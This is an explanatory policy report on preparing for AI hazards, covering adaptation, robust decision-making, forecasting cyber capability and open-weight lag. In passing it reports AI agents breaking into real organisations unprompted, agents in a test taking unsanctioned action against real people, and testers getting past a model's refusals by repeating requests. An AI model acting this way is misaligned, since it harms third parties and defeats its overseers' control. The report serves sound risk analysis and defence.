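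## Preparing broadly instead of ranking finely

A hospital with offline copies of its patient records can recover faster from a criminal attack, an AI agent that breaks in unprompted, a faulty software update or a flood, and it can make the copies without knowing which of these is most likely. People who favour broad preparation want organisations to put more effort into measures like this and less into ranking hazards.

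The case for preparing broadly depends on two claims about timing. If nobody can foresee a capability jump, a ranking may be out of date soon after it is finished. If harm follows the jump quickly, there is no time to build a new defence after correcting the ranking. The Delphi study of 272 experts still could not separate the top risks after three months of questions, which is long enough for a hospital to run several emergency drills.

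Another argument is that the probabilities behind a ranking mean very little. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes two sound ways to estimate a probability. A car insurer can use records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophes have no such records or rules, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

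This argument is strong for disasters that have never happened, but weaker for scams and ordinary break-ins, which offer at least some past cases to learn from.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

The best AI models are expensive to build, but the cost of matching any particular ability falls quickly afterwards. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists indefinitely without ever more intrusive controls. But they do have a limited period, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", when they know what terrorists will soon be able to do.

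For computer security, Toner suggests using the buffer to help power companies and other essential services improve their defences, to build the newest models' skills into defensive software, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

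A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it sooner. Suppose a test shows that a model can attack water systems, and criminals will have a similar model nine months later. If water companies need a year to prepare, delaying the release of similar models by three months would give them just enough time.

Toner's approach still requires monitoring capabilities, because somebody has to run the test. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

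Toner limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents were OpenAI's own, so it didn't matter how long it would take criminals to get a similar model.

### Three points at which to intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to respond to AI risks. Developers can change what a model does or who can use it, while the rest of society can reduce the harm that follows once people have the model. Countries have a similar choice with climate change, where they can cut emissions or build flood walls. The paper calls society's response adaptation, and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy.

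| Measure | Purpose | Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Attacks on essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stop harmful use from succeeding | Train staff and limit access to sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Install backup power and practise restarting the grid |

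Remedies often work against a wider range of threats than the other measures do. A hospital's backup generator works whether an AI agent, a criminal or a storm cut off the electricity, while training staff to spot fraudulent emails helps only against attacks that use them.

Bernardi and colleagues start with a particular route to harm, rather than preparing for everything equally. They look for measures that would block that route, put the best ones into practice and check whether they work. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating these steps. A hospital group could build this capacity by employing a small team that can assess unfamiliar threats, instead of buying equipment for every threat in advance.

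They also explain that useful measures may never happen if people don't know about them, institutions lack the money or technical skill, or countries fail to cooperate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they probably won't have that long to act on most AI hazards.

### Measures that help whatever AI becomes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. Others expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people that its developers might not be able to control. Some policies that would help in one case would hurt in the other. For example, publishing open-weight models gives defenders more tools and stops a few companies from controlling the technology, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain.

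*AI as Normal Technology* deals with this by sorting resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the knowledge needed for good policy, for example by hiring technical experts in government
- direct protections that help in either case, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, and legal protection for whistleblowers
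- measures that help if AI develops gradually but could make superintelligence harder to control, such as open-weight releases

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously while preparing to change course.

They have since revised parts of their view. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extended the case for resilience beyond catastrophes to more gradual harms. It noted that delusions linked to chatbots had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

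Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made a larger revision a year later, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyber attacks, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during testing. They now consider cyber attacks an urgent risk and want similar investment in defences against other specific risks, including biological ones.

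They say they have always favoured dealing with specific risks, so they don't see this as a reversal. But calling one risk urgent ranks it, even without a probability attached.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing between options when the planner does not trust probabilities. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, recommends it for AI policy. The planner works out how each option would perform in many different futures, often thousands, and finds the futures in which each option fails. The planner then chooses the option that fails least badly.

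One way to measure failure is regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best available choice would have been:

regret = cost of the chosen option − cost of the best option in the same future

This table applies the method to a hospital group with three options and three futures, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the cost of the measure plus any damage, in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets. "General readiness" means spare staff, emergency supplies and drills.

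| Option | Wave of AI break-ins | Engineered outbreak | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defences | 30 (0) | 100 (60) | 10 (0) | 60 |
| Outbreak preparations | 110 (80) | 40 (0) | 12 (2) | 80 |
| General readiness | 55 (25) | 65 (25) | 15 (5) | 25 |

If the group chose cyber defences and an outbreak occurred, for instance, it would face costs of £100 million. Outbreak preparations would have kept costs to £40 million, so the regret is £60 million. General readiness is not the cheapest option in any of the three futures, but it has the smallest maximum regret, so the group would choose it.

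Climate researchers have used the same rule on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes how researchers built 100 models from the published literature and used them to produce candidate policies. They then tested the policies across the models to find the one with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, allowing for doubt about the models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

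The choice depends heavily on which futures the planner includes. If the hospital group had left out the outbreak, cyber defences would have had no regret and been the clear choice. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a long slowdown in AI to an "intelligence explosion". These help planners notice futures they have overlooked, though such a small set could easily omit the future that matters.

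Ignoring probabilities can also be expensive. Suppose the group had good reason to put the chance of the break-ins at 20% and the chance of the outbreak at 5%. The expected cost would be £18.5 million with cyber defences and £25.5 million with general readiness, so the robust choice would cost £7 million more on average. The method makes most sense when planners can't trust even rough probabilities, or when they couldn't survive the worst outcome.

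The most useful step may be finding where each option fails. Cyber defences do badly only in the outbreak scenario, so the group could add a stock of protective equipment and test the combination as a fourth option.

### Disease X

Public health offers a precedent for preparing for an unidentified hazard. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research, alongside known threats such as Ebola. Disease X stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. Listing it gave researchers a reason to work on tools they could adapt to a new disease, such as vaccine platforms.

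COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. Such platforms helped vaccine developers, but millions of people still died. The list entry alone could not provide factories or hospital beds.

An AI testing institute could copy the idea by keeping, say, a tenth of its staff time free for hazards not on its list. The comparison is limited, because doctors preparing for Disease X knew that they would need tests, treatments and protective equipment. An unnamed AI hazard could be a network intrusion or a chatbot that harms vulnerable users, and these have almost no defences in common. Reserving skilled people is therefore probably more useful than stockpiling equipment.

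Exercises can show what those people would lack in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND, an American research institute, ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises revealed gaps in capabilities and problems within institutions. Fixing some of these may also help in a natural pandemic.

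### Britain's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced a set of measures that combines broad preparation with defences against particular hazards. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government will extend this work. The repairs should help against human attackers as well as AI agents. But the announcement doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many remain, so it's hard to judge from the total how much safer the systems are.

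The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Further work will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which could provide some of the early lessons that aviation gets from its confidential reports. In October, the government had not yet settled the details.

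By the start of December, the government was investigating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports the prime minister's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The attack shows that a government may need a programme soon after announcing it. It isn't evidence that the October measures failed, since they had barely begun and the pilots may not have covered the systems involved.

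### What broad preparation costs

The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. A pound spent on a school's network can't also pay for tests of a new model, so even a "no regret" policy leaves less money for other measures. Bernardi and colleagues accept this and want researchers to compare how much protection each measure provides for the money.

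Supporters can reply that a broad measure can justify its cost by reducing losses from several hazards at once. Suppose a hospital group faces five hazards, each with an expected loss of £2 million. A measure that cuts every loss by 30% saves £3 million, while one that cuts a single loss by 80% saves only £1.6 million. But if one of the five hazards instead has an expected loss of £10 million, a specific defence that cuts that loss by 80% saves £8 million, while the broad measure saves £5.4 million. Broad preparation therefore saves more when no hazard stands out, but finding out whether one does requires at least a rough ranking.

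Another benefit, RAND suggested in July 2026, is that firms and countries that manage damaging AI incidents well may gain an advantage over their rivals if such incidents become more common. That could persuade a finance minister who is unmoved by warnings about unlikely disasters.

Political incentives are harder to overcome. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A government can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and the companies bear most of the burden. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, since open-weight models are not far behind. Their explanation fits the American government they describe, but it also means their preferred policy depends on institutions they consider weak.

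### Defences that have to come first

Some hazards need a specific defence long before the emergency. Masks protect against many airborne diseases, but most vaccines have to match the pathogen. Similarly, a hospital's offline records won't help someone whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion, and the hospital can't install a firewall around an AI developer's test environment.

A plan to restore services would be of little use if people never regained control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment to limit what such a system could attack.

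Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in better methods for controlling agents and making sure companies use existing ones. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If they are right, a fairly cheap and specific precaution at one company would have done more than general readiness at every possible target.

Broad preparation can speed up specific defences, as vaccine platforms did for COVID-19. A government with experienced security staff can repair a newly discovered flaw sooner than one that has to hire them first. The added speed helps only if there is some time between the warning and the harm.

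### Readiness without a trigger

A reserve of people or equipment may sit unused if nobody has decided when to call on it. For example, nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, so it could not help before then.

Warning levels are one way to connect a signal to a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels for signs that people are losing control of AI systems. Level 0 means normal operation. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people are using. A government could agree in advance to put its response team on call at level 2. The Hugging Face attack would have been hard to classify because it began in a test but reached a real company, so the rules would also need to specify who decides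 in doubtful cases.

Supporters of broad preparation mostly accept the need for triggers. The LessWrong post recommends combining robust decisions with adaptive plans, which change as events unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor have planned to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. Like Toner, they would still want someone to monitor what new models can do.

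## How much warning there is before harm

A trigger agreed in advance helps only if it leaves enough time to act before harm occurs. That time depends on foresight and delay. Foresight here means the time between a credible forecast of a new ability and the first model that has it, and delay means the time between that model and the first harm.

lead time = foresight + delay

If forecasters see an ability coming three months ahead and criminals first use it five months after it arrives, defenders have eight months of lead time. If nobody sees it coming, they have five. Recent experience suggests that forecasters are poor at predicting particular abilities, even though AI's overall progress has been fairly regular. The delay between an ability's arrival and its first criminal use varies much more, from a few days to several years.

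### A steady average and sudden jumps

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it put the recent rise at about 15 points a year, and a later update put it at 14. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Extending the trend in 2025 would have given a close estimate of the 2026 score.

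Scores on a single test can jump within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the same standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with extra features that OpenAI had designed for long tasks, so a change in the software around a model can also make scores jump.

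An average can hide a jump in the one ability that matters. Suppose an index is the average score on 20 tests. In spring, every score rises by 4 points, so the index rises by 4. In summer, 19 scores rise by only 1 point, but the score for attacking computer networks rises by 61. The index again rises by 4, because (19 + 61) ÷ 20 = 4. Epoch's method is more complicated, but any single number for general ability loses the same kind of detail.

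Jumps can also happen when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A network attack takes many steps, and one failure can end it. If a model completes each of *n* steps with the same independent probability *q*, then:

chance of completing the attack = *q*^*n*

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
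|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, since some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry. But the formula shows how a modest gain in reliability can turn an attack that almost never works into one that works half the time.

There is good reason to record partial progress as well as complete successes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Counting only full takeovers would have given every earlier model a zero, including those that got most of the way.

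Scores on other cyber tests jumped later in the year. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, compares how well Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real systems. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, so even a large jump can leave some dangerous abilities out of reach.

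### The forecasters' record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, predicted AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

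Four questions are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill, and unlikely things sometimes happen. But the biosecurity specialists who expected models to match expert virologists only after 2030 also underestimated progress. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

Extending a measured trend avoids some of the guesswork, but the trend can change. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, a figure DSIT published in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the November figure implies that tasks become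 2.8 times as long (2^(12/8)), and the February figure 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)). The growth factor a planner would expect for the next year therefore roughly doubled in three months.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off break. The February estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the tasks were too easy for AISI to measure how far Mythos Preview had beaten the trend. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and the model completed all six every time.

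AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a practice network that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. A team that tests a model only once, at release, would miss an improvement like this.

AISI's worst forecast was that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, its hardest test, which simulates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports both the forecast and the five months AISI spent building the test. The first time AISI used it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December.

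The models had to obtain a form of an administrator's password that would give them control of the research systems. AISI had not planted a route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Time and cost per success therefore still showed progress after the success rate had reached 100%.

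Part of AISI's error may come from the test, because a fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and some of Windows' normal protections were off. Even so, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says AISI admitted that cyber progress had outpaced its forecasts in 2026 even though it kept raising them. AISI gets to test models before their release, so most other organisations should expect their forecasts to be worse.

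Forecasting may also get harder. On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. They believe that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also think that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This is expert judgement rather than a measurement of how soon it might happen. If they are right about the acceleration, a trend fitted to past models will tend to predict that new abilities will arrive later than they do.

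### From a first warning to an attack on a ministry

The best-dated evidence on the delay between an AI capability and harm comes from computer intrusion. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, forecast that AI could help attackers exploit flaws much faster by 2027. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports the agency's warning that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks, already down to days, could shrink to hours.

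A test of what a model can do alone may overestimate the delay before people can do harm with it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it made public that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also released that September, could reliably complete cyber tasks of only about 16 minutes by itself. The attackers made up for such limits by choosing the targets and directing the work.

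After Mythos Preview's success in April 2026, the British government wrote to business leaders. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the letter recommended the same precautions firms should take against ordinary attacks. From September, the NCSC recorded several incidents in which attackers used autonomous testing tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

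Tools such as ARTEX use AI agents to search a network for weaknesses. Developers built them so that network owners could test their defences, but criminals can also download them for free. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that in early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The agency published advice on the tools on 24 November.

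On Saturday 28 November, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack. Two days later, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He said there was no evidence that they had taken personal data, and that benefit payments were continuing, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Many of the department's online services were still unavailable on the fifth day, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

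The table shows how long before the ministry's announcement each sign appeared.

| Sign | Date | Time before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The NCSC forecasts faster AI-assisted attacks | May 2025 | About 18 months |
| Anthropic reports the espionage campaign | November 2025 | About 12 months |
| AISI's estimated doubling time falls to 4.7 months | February 2026 | About 9 months |
| Mythos Preview takes over a practice network | April 2026 | About 7 months |
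| The NCSC starts to see incidents involving autonomous tools | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| The NCSC's head warns of an unprecedented rise | Early November 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| The NCSC publishes advice on the tools | 24 November 2026 | 4 days |

Organisations that started in April had about seven months to replace default passwords and take unneeded systems off the internet, which should have been enough, but those that waited for the November advice had almost no time. Replacing old systems that can't run modern security software can take years, so even the May 2025 forecast may have come too late for some organisations.

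Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were at the time, and none of them named a target or a date.

### What the November reports do not prove

Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He didn't give the number. If there were 12 reports in those six months, his statement would be true whether November had 13 or 1,300. He said the reports came from public and private organisations, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* points out that he gave no breakdown.

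A report also doesn't always mean a serious incident. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Only 337, about 18%, needed the agency's support, and 80 were nationally significant. The share of serious cases might be higher or lower in the November reports.

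People may have become more willing to report attacks, or quicker to blame AI for them. Horne's warning and the news coverage that month gave them reasons to look, and the NCSC's advice of 24 November explained how to recognise an attack by agents. Planned legislation would require organisations to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, and could also raise the count once it takes effect.

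In the ministry's case, the speed and nature of the attack are reasonable evidence of automation, but investigators had not established who was responsible or published technical details. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which model the attackers used or how much it contributed.

Even if the rise is entirely real, it does not show that criminals had obtained the abilities that AISI measured in Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among the weaknesses exploited by the tools that worried the NCSC. These tools don't rely on newly discovered flaws, or even on known ones that owners haven't fixed. Attackers often run them on open-weight models or through illegally resold access to commercial ones. The company Infrawatch found such tools on 8,105 machines.

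The NCSC's 2025 forecast was right that AI would speed up attacks, but partly wrong about how. It focused on the time needed to exploit software flaws. The attacks the NCSC described in autumn 2026 used weaknesses that people could have exploited years earlier, if searching for them had been worth the effort. Free tools made the search easy. For these attacks, the delay before harm depended less on the most advanced models than on how long it took someone to build a convenient tool and others to adopt it.

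The threat from the most capable models may develop on a separate timetable. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the Zero Energy results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. Zero Energy had automatic defences but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

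Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws within hours instead of days. A risk register with a five-year rating for intrusion would need a new rating after about a year.

### When restricted access stops protecting

Restricting access to a model's most dangerous skills protects people only until an open-weight model has the same skills. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

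AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag by matching open-weight models with earlier closed ones that performed about as well. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by five months on the same tasks. On practice networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Across AI abilities in general, the lag is about four months.

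Adding the cyber lag to a model's release date gives a rough end date for the protection:

end of protection = release date + open-weight lag

| Closed model | Release | Open-weight equivalent, after 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |

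The dates for the two Astra models fit the NCSC's expectation that open-weight models will probably have comparable cyber skills during 2027. The dates for Mythos Preview are less certain. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, listed on AISI's website, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills. The estimate of four to seven months also comes from only two models. If the older lag of six to ten months applied to GPT-6 Astra, the protection would last until some time between March and July 2027.

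Protection could also end sooner if someone steals a closed model, a user gets past its safeguards, or another company sells a model with similar capabilities and weaker controls. Defenders should therefore plan for the earlier end of the range.

Once an open-weight equivalent arrives, it may also be much cheaper to use. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices. A criminal who could afford one attempt with Opus 4.5 could make more than 40 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers, who got past its occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

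Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace an old system that a model like Astra could break into. If the group starts when the model is released, and criminals get an equivalent model four to seven months later, the warning is two to five months too short. The group would have to start before the release, based on a forecast, or find a quicker measure such as disconnecting the system from the internet.

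### Sexualised images made with Grok

Some harms happen before anyone can make even a quick repair. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Many used it to remove clothing from pictures of women, and sometimes of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

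That is about 190 images a minute. The estimate was scaled up from a sample and could be far off, but even a tenth of it would be 300,000 images. X limited image generation on the site to paying users on 9 January 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes on 14 January. These responses were fast for a large company and a regulator, but they all came after the 11 days covered by the estimate.

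The harm spread so fast because X already had an enormous number of users, the photographs were already on the site, and users could make an image by typing a short request. They could also post the result immediately where the victim and other users would see it.

This harm should have been easier to foresee. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, so a test of new abilities would have added little. The change was that X, a popular site, let its users do this with almost no effort or cost. The useful time to intervene was before the launch, when X could have tried the obvious harmful requests and delayed the feature until Grok refused them.

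### AI in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Dozens of countries were about to hold elections, and AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. Within days, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

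Few of the feared effects followed. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its apps around major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what people post, but the figure is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's findings.

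The hardest part of changing an election with a fake has always been getting it in front of undecided voters and persuading enough of them to affect the result. AI made fakes cheaper to produce, but they were already cheap. This fits the wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that people and institutions adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve.

The danger to elections may still have been real. Small effects on voters are hard to measure, and the warnings may have made platforms and journalists more careful. Most of the cases were fake pictures, recordings and text, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one to one. But a monitoring team that spent most of 2024 watching for election deepfakes would have had less time for the scams and sexual images that people were already making with the same tools.

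### What sets the pace

The time between a model gaining an ability and harm occurring depends mainly on what else has to happen first. In the Grok case, users only had to type a request. Accidents involving agents can be just as quick, because a developer may connect an agent to real systems before anyone outside has heard of the model. Even testing can cause harm. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Warnings for these hazards have to come from checks before a launch or a test. Once the launch or test begins, people may have only hours or days to limit the damage.

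Deliberate attacks on computer networks have usually come months after a new AI capability appears, because attackers have to obtain a suitable model, turn it into a working tool and find targets. The open-weight lag roughly indicates when they will be able to obtain a suitable model. State-backed attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model, as the espionage campaign showed, because they have the resources to work around a commercial model's safeguards and supply the skills it lacks.

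Harms that depend on physical work or on changing many people's behaviour are more likely to take years. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, and the novices in the 2026 trial did not clearly gain that skill from AI. Mass unemployment would require thousands of firms to reorganise their work. These delays are the least certain because there are few cases to measure them from. Even if the first biological attack took years to come, it would be just as sudden for its victims.

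Gradual harms may begin long before there is evidence of them. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can begin within weeks of someone's first conversation, but researchers may need years to show that it is widespread. A regulator that waited for their results could wrongly conclude from the delay that the harm develops slowly.

A hazard can also develop faster without a jump in the best models' capabilities. Searching thousands of networks for default passwords used to take attackers time, but free tools eliminated most of that work in 2026. A laboratory service that let customers order complicated biological work online could similarly shorten a step that now takes years of training. Someone who expects a hazard to take years should therefore write down which step is slowing it and check for new products and services that make that step easier.

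## Why exposure is hard to see in advance

Even a warning that comes months early has to reach the right people. After a model took over a practice network in April 2026, the British government wrote to business leaders in general. To contact the firms in most danger, the government would have needed to know what software each firm ran, which suppliers it relied on and what its AI agents could do. The 2025 Delphi study's ratings are for sectors, so a regulator can't use them to decide which banks to call.

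Exposure is hard to see in advance because organisations keep poor records of their own AI use, and suppliers build AI into products that don't appear to use it. New models can also turn apparently safe systems into targets, and people keep changing what their agents are allowed to do.

### Nobody has a complete inventory

Official figures for AI use in British finance differ widely, and they don't show which firms would be in trouble if their AI failed. A survey by the government's technology department in early 2025 found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. A survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in 2024, put the figure at about 75%. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives both figures and notes that, across the economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate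 of smaller ones. Both figures may be accurate if the regulators heard from more large firms.

Inconsistent definitions also make exposure harder to see. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions, whose definitions of AI varied widely. Firms' descriptions differ too. If two banks buy and adapt the same model, one may report it as a supplier's system and the other as its own.

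### AI inside other companies' products

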